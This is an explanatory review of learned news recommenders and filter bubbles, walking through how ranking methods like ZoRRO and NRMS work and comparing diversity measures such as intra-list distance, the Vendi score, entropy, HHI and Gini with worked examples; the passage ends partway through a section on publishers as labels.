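# Filter bubbles and diversity loss in learned news recommenders

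## How a news recommender learns, and what narrowing means

A news recommender is software that chooses which articles a news site, app or newsletter shows to each reader, and in what order. Work on such systems goes back to the mid-1990s. Aggregators such as Google News, which collect stories from many publishers, adopted them early. Newspapers and public broadcasters have been slower to do so and usually let editors choose part of the page. Most recommenders learn from clicks. Critics fear that software built to win clicks will show readers more and more articles like those they have already clicked, narrowing the range of news they see. This is popularly called a filter bubble. Whether it happens depends on how the software turns clicks into rankings and on what counts as narrowing.

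### From the pool to the click

For six days in November 2024, the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet tested several recommenders on its live website. *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up in enough detail to follow a single request through it.

When a reader opens the page, the software picks recommendations from a pool of 250 articles, not from the newspaper's whole archive. A fixed rule fills the pool with the most popular recent articles. The pool is the same for every reader, and the site refreshed it throughout the test. Much of the selection therefore happens before any personalisation, which is choosing or ordering articles differently for each reader.

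Next, each candidate gets a score for this particular reader. The software holds an embedding of every article: a list of numbers that represents the article, built so that similar articles get similar numbers. A story about a football transfer lies close to one about a new coach and far from one about mortgage rates. ZoRRO, the simple method that gives the paper its name, compares a candidate with every article the reader has clicked before, adds up the similarities, and discounts the total for age:

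$$\text{score} = e^{-\lambda t} \times \sum_{\text{clicked articles}} \text{similarity}(\text{candidate}, \text{clicked article})$$

Here *t* is the candidate's age in hours and λ sets how fast its score decays. When Kruse and colleagues tuned the method on stored logs, a λ of 0.015 worked best. At that setting, a day-old article keeps about 70% of its score and a two-day-old article just under half.

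Other systems add freshness to the score instead of multiplying by it. *More of the Same?* (Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, 2025) describes an experimental feed, built for volunteers, in which similarity to the reader's saved articles made up 60% of the score and freshness 40%. Although this formula rewards similarity, it can still rank a less similar article higher if that article is newer. If both measures run from 0 to 1, a brand-new story with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.70, while an older story with a similarity of 0.9 and a freshness of 0.2 scores 0.62.

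The software sorts the pool by score and shows the top five. The reader clicks something or moves on, and the site records which. The usual measure of success is click-through rate (CTR), the share of articles shown that readers click. At Ekstra Bladet, a neural network called NRMS reached 4.33% and ZoRRO 4.19%, against 2.96% for a list of the most popular articles. Those gains are large for a news site, but CTR is a crude measure. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of live tests and gives reasons to treat CTR with caution. In 2010, Liu and colleagues raised CTR on Google News's recommended items by 30% without raising it for the site as a whole, so the recommendations apparently drew clicks from other parts of the page. In Japan, Iizuka and colleagues found that low-quality articles can get many clicks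 from people who then don't finish them.

A click affects later recommendations in two ways. It immediately becomes part of the reader's history, so the next request starts from a different profile. If the system has learned weights, engineers also retrain it from time to time on the accumulated record of what readers saw and clicked. ZoRRO has no learned weights, but a few clicks on football will still make later football stories rank higher. Recommendations influence clicks, which in turn influence later recommendations. This feedback loop is central to the worry about filter bubbles.

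A model that identifies articles only by ID number works badly for news, because each morning's articles are new. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe, in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, how they built POPROX, a research newsletter that sends Associated Press articles to volunteers. They chose NRMS, a model that works from headlines. It turns each headline into an embedding, compresses the embeddings of everything a reader has clicked into one embedding for the reader, and scores a candidate article by how well the two match. Higley and colleagues suspect that a single embedding serves people with several unrelated interests badly, so someone who follows both ice hockey and monetary policy may end up with a profile that fits neither very well. If so, some narrowing could come from the way the software stores a reader's tastes, whatever goal its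 designers set.

### Three kinds of learner

NRMS predicts clicks. Engineers train it on stored logs, adjusting its weights until the articles people clicked score higher than the ones they ignored. Kruse and colleagues compared each clicked article with four unclicked ones. The weakness of the logs is that they record reactions only to articles that some earlier system showed. If a reader has never been shown an opera review, the log holds no evidence on whether that reader would click one, and the model's prediction has to rely on data about other people or similar articles.

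A contextual bandit fills such gaps by experiment. It picks an item based on what it knows of the situation, such as the reader's history or the time of day, then observes the immediate reward, usually a click. It has to balance trying new items against using known ones. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019) describes the simplest way to do this, which is to take the best-scoring option most of the time and a random one with some small probability. If that probability is 5%, about one slot in twenty goes to an article chosen without regard to the reader's history. This adds some variety, though its purpose is to gather information, and a bandit may explore very little once its reward estimates become more certain.

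Reinforcement learning brings in the future. The system chooses actions to maximise reward summed over time, with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A made-up case shows how a bandit and reinforcement learning differ. A crime story has a 10% chance of a click now but leaves the reader only 5% likely to click on the next visit. A local politics story has an 8% chance now and 9% next time. A bandit picks the crime story because it has the higher chance of a click now. With γ at 0.9, reinforcement learning values the crime story at 0.10 + 0.045 = 0.145 and the politics story at 0.08 + 0.081 = 0.161, so it picks the politics story. This calculation doesn't favour variety in itself, and if a repetitive feed kept people coming back, reinforcement learning would produce a repetitive feed.

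All three usually use a score for how well an article matches the reader's known interests. Wu and colleagues' survey *Personalized News Recommendation* (2021) warns that ranking on this match alone may bring up news similar to what the reader clicked before, and so cause a filter bubble.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, looked forward to the Daily Me, a newspaper printed in an edition of one. In the same passage, which Elon University keeps in a database of early predictions about the internet, he imagined a "Daily Us" for Sunday afternoons, when people want to come across things they never knew would interest them, and a knob for turning personalisation up or down. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) later asked in *Republic.com* whether a Daily Me would be good for democracy if citizens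 saw only opinions they already held.

The worry takes its name from the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. The book opens with two friends searching Google for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, recounts that one got investment information and the other got news. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser named Yahoo News and Google News among the filters and complained that what people are likely to click is not what they need to know. His book also describes a "you loop", in which clicking on a topic brings more articles about it, and these prime the reader to click again. Dahlgren (2021) quotes this description in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*.

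The BP story shows that two people got different results, but not that either set was less varied than an unpersonalised one or had shrunk. Pariser never specified which of these a filter bubble was, and researchers have since proposed their own definitions. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists five. Bruns defines a filter bubble as forming when a group of people choose to communicate mainly with each other, which an ordinary news ranking could hardly bring about. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. The system's recommendations to one person must grow less varied over time, on whichever kind of variety is measured, and the cause must be choices made by those who run or influence the recommender.

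Findings on filter bubbles conflict partly because studies use the term for different things. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, examined 40 empirical studies and found three recurring objects of study: what the system recommends, what people do with the recommendations, and what people come to prefer. One study can find no change in the recommendations while another finds that people click on a narrower range of news, and both can be right. Dahlgren similarly objects that writers conflate two claims of different scale. He considers the claim that personalisation gives people different information well supported but trivial, and the claim that it divides society interesting but mostly speculative.

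### What can narrow

Exposure diversity is the variety of what a reader is shown, and consumption diversity is the variety of what the reader clicks or reads. A page with five topics gives broad exposure even to someone who only opens football stories. A recommender controls exposure directly, but it affects consumption only through the reader's choices. Click data from one site is also an incomplete record of consumption, because it leaves out whatever the person reads elsewhere.

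Individual diversity, the variety within one reader's news, can also diverge from aggregate diversity, the variety across the whole audience's news. In a test that shows this, Kruse and colleagues scored each list of five articles by how much its articles differed from one another, and measured coverage, roughly the share of the pool that reached any reader. They also calculated what a random draw from the pool would have given.

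| Ranking | Variety within a list | Coverage of the pool | Share of sport | Share of general news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS | 0.72 | 0.55 | 41.1% | 21.3% |
| ZoRRO | 0.54 | 0.49 | 27.1% | 47.2% |
| Most popular | 0.79 | 0.23 | 12.0% | 47.7% |
| Random draw | 0.77 | 1.00 | 44.2% | 23.7% |

The popularity ranking gave individual readers the most varied lists but the audience as a whole the least varied news, because at any moment everyone got the same five articles. On a fixed pool of 250 articles, that is a coverage of 0.02 (5/250). Online, coverage rose to 0.23 as the most popular articles changed from day to day. NRMS made individual lists a little less varied but spread the audience over more than twice as much of the pool. A reader's news can be narrow without being unlike everyone else's, or the reverse, though Pariser's account of the filter bubble combines the two. *Quantifying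 the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) summarises simulation work by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, who argue that a filter bubble can occur with either high or low variety between readers.

Narrowing also depends on which kind of variety is measured. A list can cover many topics but come from a single publisher, or hold five articles on immigration that disagree with one another. On a newspaper's own site, the source barely varies. The level of detail in the categories matters too. A reader who moves from general sport to only handball would not be counted as narrowing their reading if "sport" is the smallest category. According to the same summary, Sukiennik, Gao and Li found that the measured bubble grew stronger as the classification became more detailed.

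Under the definition Michiels and colleagues propose, a filter bubble requires a decline in diversity, not just a low level of it. A feed that has carried only football since the first day is therefore not a filter bubble, but one that goes from very broad to fairly broad may be. A reader worried about missing the news would probably mind the football feed more.

### Narrower than what?

NRMS filled 41% of its slots with sport, slightly less than the 44% expected from a random draw from the pool but more than three times the share in the popularity ranking. The popularity comparison alone would suggest that NRMS was catering to a taste for sport. Both comparisons are valid. The popularity ranking represents what readers would get if the site switched personalisation off and ranked by clicks, while comparison with the random draw isolates how the ranking changed the mix of articles it received.

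For a newspaper, the more natural comparison is with a page arranged by an editor, so the variety of that page matters as much as the variety of the algorithm's selections. At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, Holzleitner and colleagues compared the site's existing unpersonalised ranking with a version in which a personalised algorithm supplied 20% of the score. Both exposure and consumption became more diverse with the personalised version. A recommender can also be compared with what readers would choose unaided, though this is the hardest comparison to observe. Someone who would go straight to the football pages anyway loses no variety when a recommender offers mostly football, and may gain some if it includes other topics.

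Tracking the same reader over time lets each person serve as their own comparison, but it isn't enough to show that the recommender caused a change. An election may end and politics drop off everyone's page, or a reader may take up a new interest and click on different stories. Stray and colleagues point out that purely observational data cannot separate the user's part in such changes from the algorithm's. Statistical adjustment helps, though it can only remove influences that someone has recorded. In *How Should We Measure Filter Bubbles?* (2023), Michiels and colleagues used a regression model to account for other influences at two western European news sites. They found a small fall in topic variety in the first weeks after people signed up, but no fall in political variety.

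A small experiment by Kasangu and colleagues shows how easily a trend in clicks can be misread. They randomly assigned 200 people to a feed of mostly familiar or mostly unfamiliar articles, and for the 166 who returned, they compared clicks in the first session with clicks 48 hours later. Clicks fell overall, and if everyone had received the unfamiliar feed, the unfamiliar articles would have seemed to be the cause. But the familiar-feed group also clicked less, going from 5.85 articles to 5.51, and the first session had required everyone to save at least five articles, which may have inflated the starting figure.

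Random assignment helps separate an algorithm's effects from those of elections and changing tastes, which affect every group alike. Ekstra Bladet randomly assigned 45% of its readers to each of two personalised methods and 10% to the popularity list, so differences between the groups' lists can reasonably be attributed to the rankings. But six days is too short to detect a slow decline in diversity. To show that an algorithm narrows people's news over time, researchers would have to keep readers in their randomly assigned groups for weeks or months and find that the difference in diversity between the groups grows.

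## Measuring diversity by the distance between articles

Studies of recommenders usually score the variety within a list, as in the Ekstra Bladet test, by computing the similarity of every pair of articles and averaging the results. The calculation is simple and needs no topic labels, but the result depends heavily on choices that papers often mention only in an appendix.

### From a pair of articles to a list

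The usual starting point is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two articles' vectors:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Suppose the vectors count just two words. One article uses "goal" three times and "vote" once, giving (3, 1), and another does the reverse, giving (1, 3). Their similarity is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. An article twice as long with the same mix of words, (6, 2), has a similarity of 1 to (3, 1), and articles with no words in common have a similarity of 0. The cosine of two embeddings can fall as low as −1 because embeddings, unlike word counts, can contain negative numbers.

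Intra-list similarity (ILS) is the average similarity over all pairs of articles in a list. Intra-list distance (ILD) is the average dissimilarity, usually 1 minus ILS. A list of *n* articles has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so:

$$\text{ILS}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(i,j),\qquad \text{ILD}=1-\text{ILS}$$

For example, a list of five articles has ten pairs. Four of the articles are about football and have a similarity of 0.6 to one another. The fifth is about politics and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Six pairs at 0.6 and four at 0.1 add up to 4.0, so ILS is 0.40 and ILD is 0.60. If an economics article with a similarity of 0.1 to everything else replaces one of the football articles, only three pairs are left at 0.6. The total drops to 2.5, so ILS falls to 0.25 and ILD rises to 0.75.

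ILS comes from work on books. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, observed that someone who bought Hermann Hesse's novels on Amazon might see only Hesse in their top five recommendations. Each suggestion was sensible, but the list was poor for a customer who also liked travel writing. Ziegler and colleagues measured the similarity of books by their places in Amazon's subject classification, though their formula accepts any similarity function. Jesse and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, report that later researchers used film genres, food ingredients and listeners' tags for musicians.

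Zhang and Hurley (2008), in *Avoiding monotony*, treated the idea more formally. They defined diversity as the average dissimilarity between items and framed choosing a list as a problem of balancing diversity against the user's preferences. Lemire (2008) recommended their paper but noted that the measure was already standard.

### One list, several scores

Ziegler and colleagues added up the similarities without averaging them. Their score for the football list would be 4.0 and would grow with every similar article added. Many later papers nevertheless cite them as the source of the average.

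Papers also define distance differently. *Contextual Hybrid Session-based News Recommendation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Moreira, Jannach and Marques, 2019) divides 1 minus similarity by two to keep distances between 0 and 1, because cosines run from −1 to 1. *From Atom to Community* (2026) uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between embeddings, which for vectors of length 1 equals √(2 − 2 × similarity). The table applies each definition to the two example lists.

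| Score | Four football, one politics | Three football, one politics, one economics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of similarities | 4.0 | 2.5 | −37.5% |
| ILS | 0.40 | 0.25 | −37.5% |
| ILD, as 1 minus similarity | 0.60 | 0.75 | +25% |
| ILD, as half of that | 0.30 | 0.375 | +25% |
| ILD, as straight-line distance | 1.07 | 1.21 | +12.5% |

The percentage change in diversity depends on whether it is measured as intra-list similarity (ILS) or intra-list distance (ILD). In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) tested several rankings on the Dutch news site NU.nl. One ranking cut ILS from 0.17 to 0.11, which they describe as a 37% improvement in diversity. Expressed as ILD, the same change is an increase from 0.83 to 0.89, or about 7%.

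The choice of vectors can matter more than how the distance between them is calculated. The simplest vectors count words. TF-IDF adjusts these counts to give more weight to words that are rare across the collection, so "penalty" counts for more than "said". Both methods rely on shared vocabulary, so a report that the central bank has raised rates may look unlike one about more expensive mortgages. Neural embeddings usually place such articles close together, because the network has learned from large amounts of text which words occur in similar contexts. At NU.nl, the TF-IDF vectors had about 35,000 entries, nearly all of them zero for any one article, while the neural embeddings had 512.

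When articles have category labels, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two articles share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. An article tagged "politics" and "economy" has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3 to one tagged "politics" and "Europe". Two articles tagged only "football" have a similarity of 1, even if one is a match report and the other an investigation into bribery.

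The choice of embedding can change the diversity score a great deal. Moreira and colleagues ran their recommender on logs from the Norwegian newspaper dataset Adressa with two kinds of embedding. One came from a network trained to predict an article's metadata, such as its category, and the other from doc2vec, which learns from the text alone. The diversity score was 0.21 with the first and 0.46 with the second. The recommender itself also used the embeddings, so its lists may have changed a little. But its accuracy was the same to three decimal places and it covered almost the same share of the articles, so most of the gap probably comes from the measurement. Moreira and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two scores cannot be compared. Switching embeddings moved the score far more than switching between eight of the nine algorithms they compared on this dataset, which all scored between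 0.211 and 0.225.

The ninth algorithm, which recommended articles similar to the last one clicked, scored only 0.096. It chose articles by their closeness in the same embeddings that the diversity score used, so a low score was partly built in. The reverse happened at NU.nl, where the ranking with the lowest ILS had removed similar articles using the same neural embeddings that Verachtert and colleagues used to calculate ILS. A version that removed them using TF-IDF lowered ILS only to 0.13. Verachtert and colleagues acknowledge that the neural version's result was unsurprising and use these scores only to check that each method worked as intended.

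Changing the embedding model may affect systems' diversity scores more than their rankings. In a test on machine-generated ideas, *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that four other embedding models ranked outputs by diversity much as the main one did, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. That test used a different diversity measure and did not involve news. Still, its result is consistent with the safest way to read ILD, which is to compare only lists scored in the same study with the same vectors.

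### Weighting by position and by relevance

ILD stays the same when the list is reordered, but readers pay more attention to the top and may not see a politics article in fifth place. Vargas and Castells (2011), in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, accounted for this by modelling how people browse. In their model, the reader starts at the top and decides after each item whether to continue, so items further down are less likely to be seen. An item counts towards diversity only to the extent that the reader is likely to see it and find it relevant.

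Moreira and colleagues adapted this approach to news. Their rank-weighted version, EILD-R (expected intra-list diversity with rank-sensitivity), takes three steps.

The first is to give each position *k* a weight that falls slowly down the list:

$$\text{disc}(k)=\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

The top five positions get weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Then, for the article at each position *k*, the formula takes a weighted average of its distances *d* to the others:

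$$D_k=\frac{\sum_{l\neq k}\text{rdisc}(l,k)\,d(k,l)}{\sum_{l\neq k}\text{rdisc}(l,k)},\qquad \text{rdisc}(l,k)=\text{disc}(\max(1,\,l-k))$$

Articles above *k* get full weight, since a reader who has reached *k* has already passed them. Articles below *k* count for less the further down they are, because the reader may stop before reaching them. (Moreira and colleagues print a 0 where the formula here has a 1, but that would mean dividing by zero for every article above *k*.) The last step averages the *D* values over the list, using the position weights again:

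$$\text{EILD-R}=\frac{\sum_k \text{disc}(k)\,D_k}{\sum_k \text{disc}(k)}$$

If distance is 1 minus similarity, the list of four football articles and one politics article has an EILD-R of 0.66 when the politics article comes first and 0.54 when it comes last. Its ILD is 0.60 in both cases.

Articles nobody wants can also raise a diversity score, a weakness that relevance weighting addresses. In Vargas and Castells's tests on film and music data, random recommendations scored highest or nearly highest on diversity when the measure left out relevance. For films, shuffling a recommender's top 500 and taking the first 50 raised the score from 0.716 to 0.728. When the measure included relevance, the same shuffle lowered the score from 0.047 to 0.012.

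EILD-RR adds this second weight. An article the reader clicked gets a relevance of 1, and any other article gets a small background value because the reader might have liked it too. Moreira and colleagues set this value to 0.02 because they tested each ranking on one clicked article and 50 unclicked ones, so the relevance of the unclicked articles adds up to 1. In Vargas and Castells's formula, relevance weights the distances inside each *D* and then multiplies each *D* in the final step. That step divides only by the position weights, so lists with more relevant articles score higher.

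Clicks can then outweigh everything else. For the same five articles, with politics at the top of the football list and a background value of 0.02, EILD-RR is about 0.32 if the reader clicks the politics article, 0.13 if the reader clicks the football article in second place, and 0.01 if the reader clicks nothing.

This affected Moreira and colleagues' results. Their own system, CHAMELEON, came seventh of nine on EILD-R for the Adressa data but first on EILD-RR. It also predicted clicks best, placing the right article in its top ten 70% of the time, against 63% for the runner-up. They reasonably conclude that it balances diversity and accuracy well. But an algorithm could improve its EILD-RR by predicting clicks better while showing each reader a slightly narrower list. ILD or EILD-R, with accuracy reported separately, is the better guide to whether optimisation narrows what people see.

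### What the average hides

Two lists of six articles can have the same ILD even when one gives the reader two stories and the other gives six. In this example, the first list has three near-identical reports of a football match and three near-identical reports of an interest-rate decision. Similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. Nine of the fifteen pairs are between groups, so ILD is 9/15 = 0.60. The second list covers six subjects, and every pair has a similarity of 0.4, so its ILD is also 0.60.

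The average can even be higher for the clustered arrangement. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square. Stacking four in each corner gave an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them out gave 0.71. In the clustered news list, replacing one of the match reports with an article on how higher interest rates hurt football clubs should make the list more diverse. But if the new article is at distance 0.5 from both groups, ILD falls from 0.60 to 0.57, because the article lies between the groups rather than far from one of them.

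An algorithm that tries to maximise ILD will tend to find such extremes. In *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) ran one on 1,000 points scattered in an ellipse, and it chose points from the two ends and none from the middle. On film data it picked films with identical sets of genres, but their example comes from a set of 23 films. A slot for five articles leaves less room for duplicates, and an ordinary news recommender doesn't maximise ILD. The problem is most serious for systems that use ILD as a target, especially with neural embeddings, where Ohsaka and Togashi expect many near-identical picks.

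List length affects ILD even though ILD is an average over pairs. A single politics article among football articles appears in 4 of the 10 pairs in a list of five, but in only 19 of the 190 pairs in a list of twenty. With the similarities used earlier, the politics article raises ILD from 0.40 to 0.60 in the short list, but only to 0.45 in the long one. NU.nl had slots of both lengths, and Moreira and colleagues scored the top ten, so a fair comparison must use the same cut-off for every list.

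ILD also compares articles only with others in the same list, so a list can score high even if it repeats yesterday's or stays close to what the reader has read before. Vargas and Castells proposed also measuring the distance between the recommended items and those in the user's history. In their film test, a recommender that matched films by genre scored low on both measures, since films that resemble a person's past choices also tend to resemble one another. The two scores can differ for a reader with several unrelated interests, whose list can be varied without containing anything new.

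### Proposed corrections

The simplest alternative is dispersion, the distance between the two most similar articles in the list. It exposes duplicates but ignores every other distance. Both five-article lists from the start of this section have a dispersion of 0.4 because each contains at least two football articles, so including the economics article doesn't change the value. In Ohsaka and Togashi's tests on real data, sets chosen to maximise dispersion reached at least 94% of the ILD achieved by a method that targets ILD directly. They recommend dispersion more for building lists than for scoring them, because a single pair of matching items can reduce it to zero.

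Their compromise, Gaussian ILD, transforms each distance before averaging:

$$d \;\rightarrow\; \sqrt{2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}$$

Beyond a point set by the parameter σ, extra distance adds almost nothing, so two very remote groups can no longer make up for duplicates within them. A large σ brings the measure close to ILD, and a small one brings it close to dispersion. Ohsaka and Togashi set σ from the distances in the list, which helps in choosing the next item but means that scores for different lists cannot be compared. A fixed σ would make them comparable, but someone would have to justify its value.

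The Vendi score has a more intuitive unit, the effective number of distinct items. It starts from the table of all pairwise similarities, divides it by *n*, finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and calculates

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Six identical articles give 1 and six with nothing in common give 6. The football list with one politics article comes to about 3.5, and swapping in the economics article raises it to about 4.1. For the two six-article lists, which ILD scores equally, the alternatives give very different results:

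| Measure | Two groups of three duplicates | Six evenly spaced articles |
|---|---|---|
| ILD | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dispersion | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian ILD, with σ = 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Adding the article on interest rates and football clubs lowered ILD, but it raises the Vendi score of the clustered list from 2.0 to 2.4. The Vendi score also has faults. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found a three-item case in which moving one item further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

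They then set three requirements for any diversity measure. Increasing the distance between two items must raise the score, replacing a duplicate with something new must raise it, and small changes in distance must not change it abruptly. None of the 14 existing measures they checked met all three. The average distance fails only the duplicate requirement, while the Vendi score fails the first two.

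Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two measures that pass the three tests. One is the sum, over all subset sizes, of the largest product of pairwise distances in any subset of that size. It is impractical to compute for large collections, but a list of five articles has only 26 subsets of two or more. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee sensible results. This measure scores the clustered six-article list higher than the evenly spaced one, 1.0 to 0.87, because multiplying many distances below 1 produces tiny numbers. A variant they suggest, which takes a root of each product to correct for the number of distances in it, gives the clustered list 1.0 and the evenly spaced one 3.0. Nobody appears to have tried either on news.

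*Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Logé, 2025) proposes making scores easier to compare by dividing the total distance in a list by the largest total possible for a list of the same length. The result runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if all the distances are halved. Logé had not yet tested the measure on data, and it would have the same main fault as the average, since a list of near-duplicates from opposite extremes could score 1. On a news site, the largest possible total would also change as articles entered and left the pool, so a reader's score could fall because an unusual story had appeared elsewhere on the site.

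*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 measures on simulated data and Wikipedia text, changing one feature at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from one another. A good measure had to rank five datasets correctly each time. Several alternatives beat the average pairwise distance on all three features. Graph Entropy, which links the items into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. Because each dataset held 10,000 items, the result applies more readily to a site's whole output than to the five articles in a slot.

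All these corrections start from the same similarities, so none can recover a difference that the vectors don't capture. An editorial for a tax rise and one against it name the same minister, tax and budget, so an embedding built to capture subject matter will probably place them close together. Replacing the second editorial with a football report would raise ILD but remove the opposing view. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) separates measures of dissimilarity, which reduce repetition in a list, from measures of whether different voices and opinions are present. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing news recommenders, includes both kinds, so researchers can report ILD alongside measures of viewpoint.

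## Measuring diversity by topic, source and viewpoint

Labels can separate opposing editorials that an embedding would place close together, if someone has labelled them by position as well as subject. Most researchers use only subject labels, and *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) finds that topic variety dominates the literature. The same formulas apply to any label, such as a topic, publisher or political party.

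### Counting topics

Suppose a reader clicks on six sport articles, three politics articles and one culture article in one month. The next month the split is eight, one and one. The simplest measure of diversity, the number of topics, is three in both months, so it does not reflect the change. The other common measures use each topic's share of the clicks, $p_i$.

Shannon entropy is 0 when every click goes to one topic and highest when the clicks are evenly spread:

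$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy has no intuitive unit, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of topics, $e^{H}$. This is the number of equally read topics that would give the same entropy. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squared shares:

$$\text{HHI}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first month, the HHI is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is also an effective number of topics, but it is lower because squaring gives the biggest topic more weight.

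The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all topics get equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many topics gets everything. With *n* topics sorted from the smallest share to the largest:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,p_i$$

| Measure | Clicks of 6, 3, 1 | Clicks of 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 3 | 3 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Effective number of topics, from entropy | 2.5 | 1.9 |
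| HHI | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Effective number of topics, from HHI | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Gini index, counting only these three topics | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Gini index, on a site with ten topics | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The last two rows describe the same clicks. Topics the reader never clicks don't change entropy or HHI, but they raise the Gini index, so a Gini score means little without the list of categories used to calculate it. Holzleitner and colleagues calculate the Gini index across the newspaper's sections, once for the articles readers saw and once for those they clicked.

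Counting topics can also hide differences between algorithms. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) compared neural recommenders on click logs from Microsoft News. In lists of 20 articles, NAML covered an average of 4.6 topics and TANR 4.7. But their average entropies correspond to about 2.4 equally common topics for NAML and 3.1 for TANR, so NAML gave much more of each list to the most common topics.

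All these measures treat any two topics as equally different. Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, object that international relations is closer to national politics than to biology. They use Rao's quadratic entropy, a measure from ecology that multiplies the shares of each ordered pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. If every pair of different topics has a distance of 1, the total is 1 minus HHI. For a reader who divides clicks equally between two topics, HHI is 0.5 regardless of which topics they are. Rao's measure is 0.10 if the topics are at a distance of 0.2, and 0.45 if the distance is 0.9.

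Möller and colleagues also warn that Shannon's and Rao's measures can stay high when a recommender leaves out small categories. Shannon entropy and HHI also stay the same when two topics swap shares, so a reader who goes from six politics clicks and three sport clicks one month to three politics and six sport the next has the same score in both months.

### Readers with few clicks

A reader who clicks once always has an HHI of 1, and a reader who clicks twice cannot score below 0.5, however broad their interests. More generally, if a reader's underlying tastes have a concentration of $C$, the expected score after *n* independent clicks is

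$$C+\frac{1-C}{n}$$

For someone whose tastes are 60% sport, 30% politics and 10% culture, *C* is 0.46. The expected HHI is 0.73 after two clicks, 0.51 after ten and 0.47 after a hundred. Entropy is biased in the same direction, making people who click little look narrower than they are. In an experiment, a recommender that gets more clicks can therefore appear to broaden people's reading even when their tastes and the mix of news are unchanged.

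A simple correction is (*n* × HHI − 1)/(*n* − 1), which gives 0.40 and 0.62 for the two months. This is the share of all pairs of clicks that fall on the same topic. It equals intra-list similarity (ILS) when pairs of articles on the same topic have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0.

The correction removes the average error but not the effect of chance. A reader whose tastes stay at 60, 30 and 10% will still have an HHI of 0.66 or more in about one in six sets of ten clicks. The apparent narrowing in the example could easily be due to chance, so researchers need either many clicks per reader or many readers.

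### Coverage and the whole audience

Definitions of coverage vary. Slokom (2024), in *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, defines catalogue coverage as the share of available articles recommended to at least one user. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a survey, defines coverage as a count of articles instead of a share, and notes that some papers use the word for the genres in a list.

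An article shown once adds as much to coverage as one shown to everybody. If a recommender makes 1,000 recommendations from 100 articles, and one article gets 901 of them while the others get one each, coverage is 100% even though nine in ten recommendations go to the same story. The Gini index across articles is 0.89, which shows the imbalance. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) reports both measures for this reason.

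Diversity for individual readers and diversity across the audience can also move in opposite directions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) examines feedback loops with data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. In the Amazon data, individual customers' choices became more varied as they relied more on recommendations, but the choices of all customers together generally became more concentrated. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the Gini index across products rose from 0.71 when customers used no recommendations to 0.95 when they relied on them fully. In the music data, the changes were small and mostly without a steady trend. Neither dataset contains news, but the popularity ranking at Ekstra Bladet produced a similar split between individual and audience diversity.

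### Publishers as labels

On an aggregator, HHI can show how evenly readers divide their attention among publishers, but it is less useful within a single newspaper. Möller and colleagues point out that European press self-regulation emphasises variety inside each quality newspaper, which a count of sources would miss. A count can also exaggerate variety, since five outlets may all carry the same agency report.

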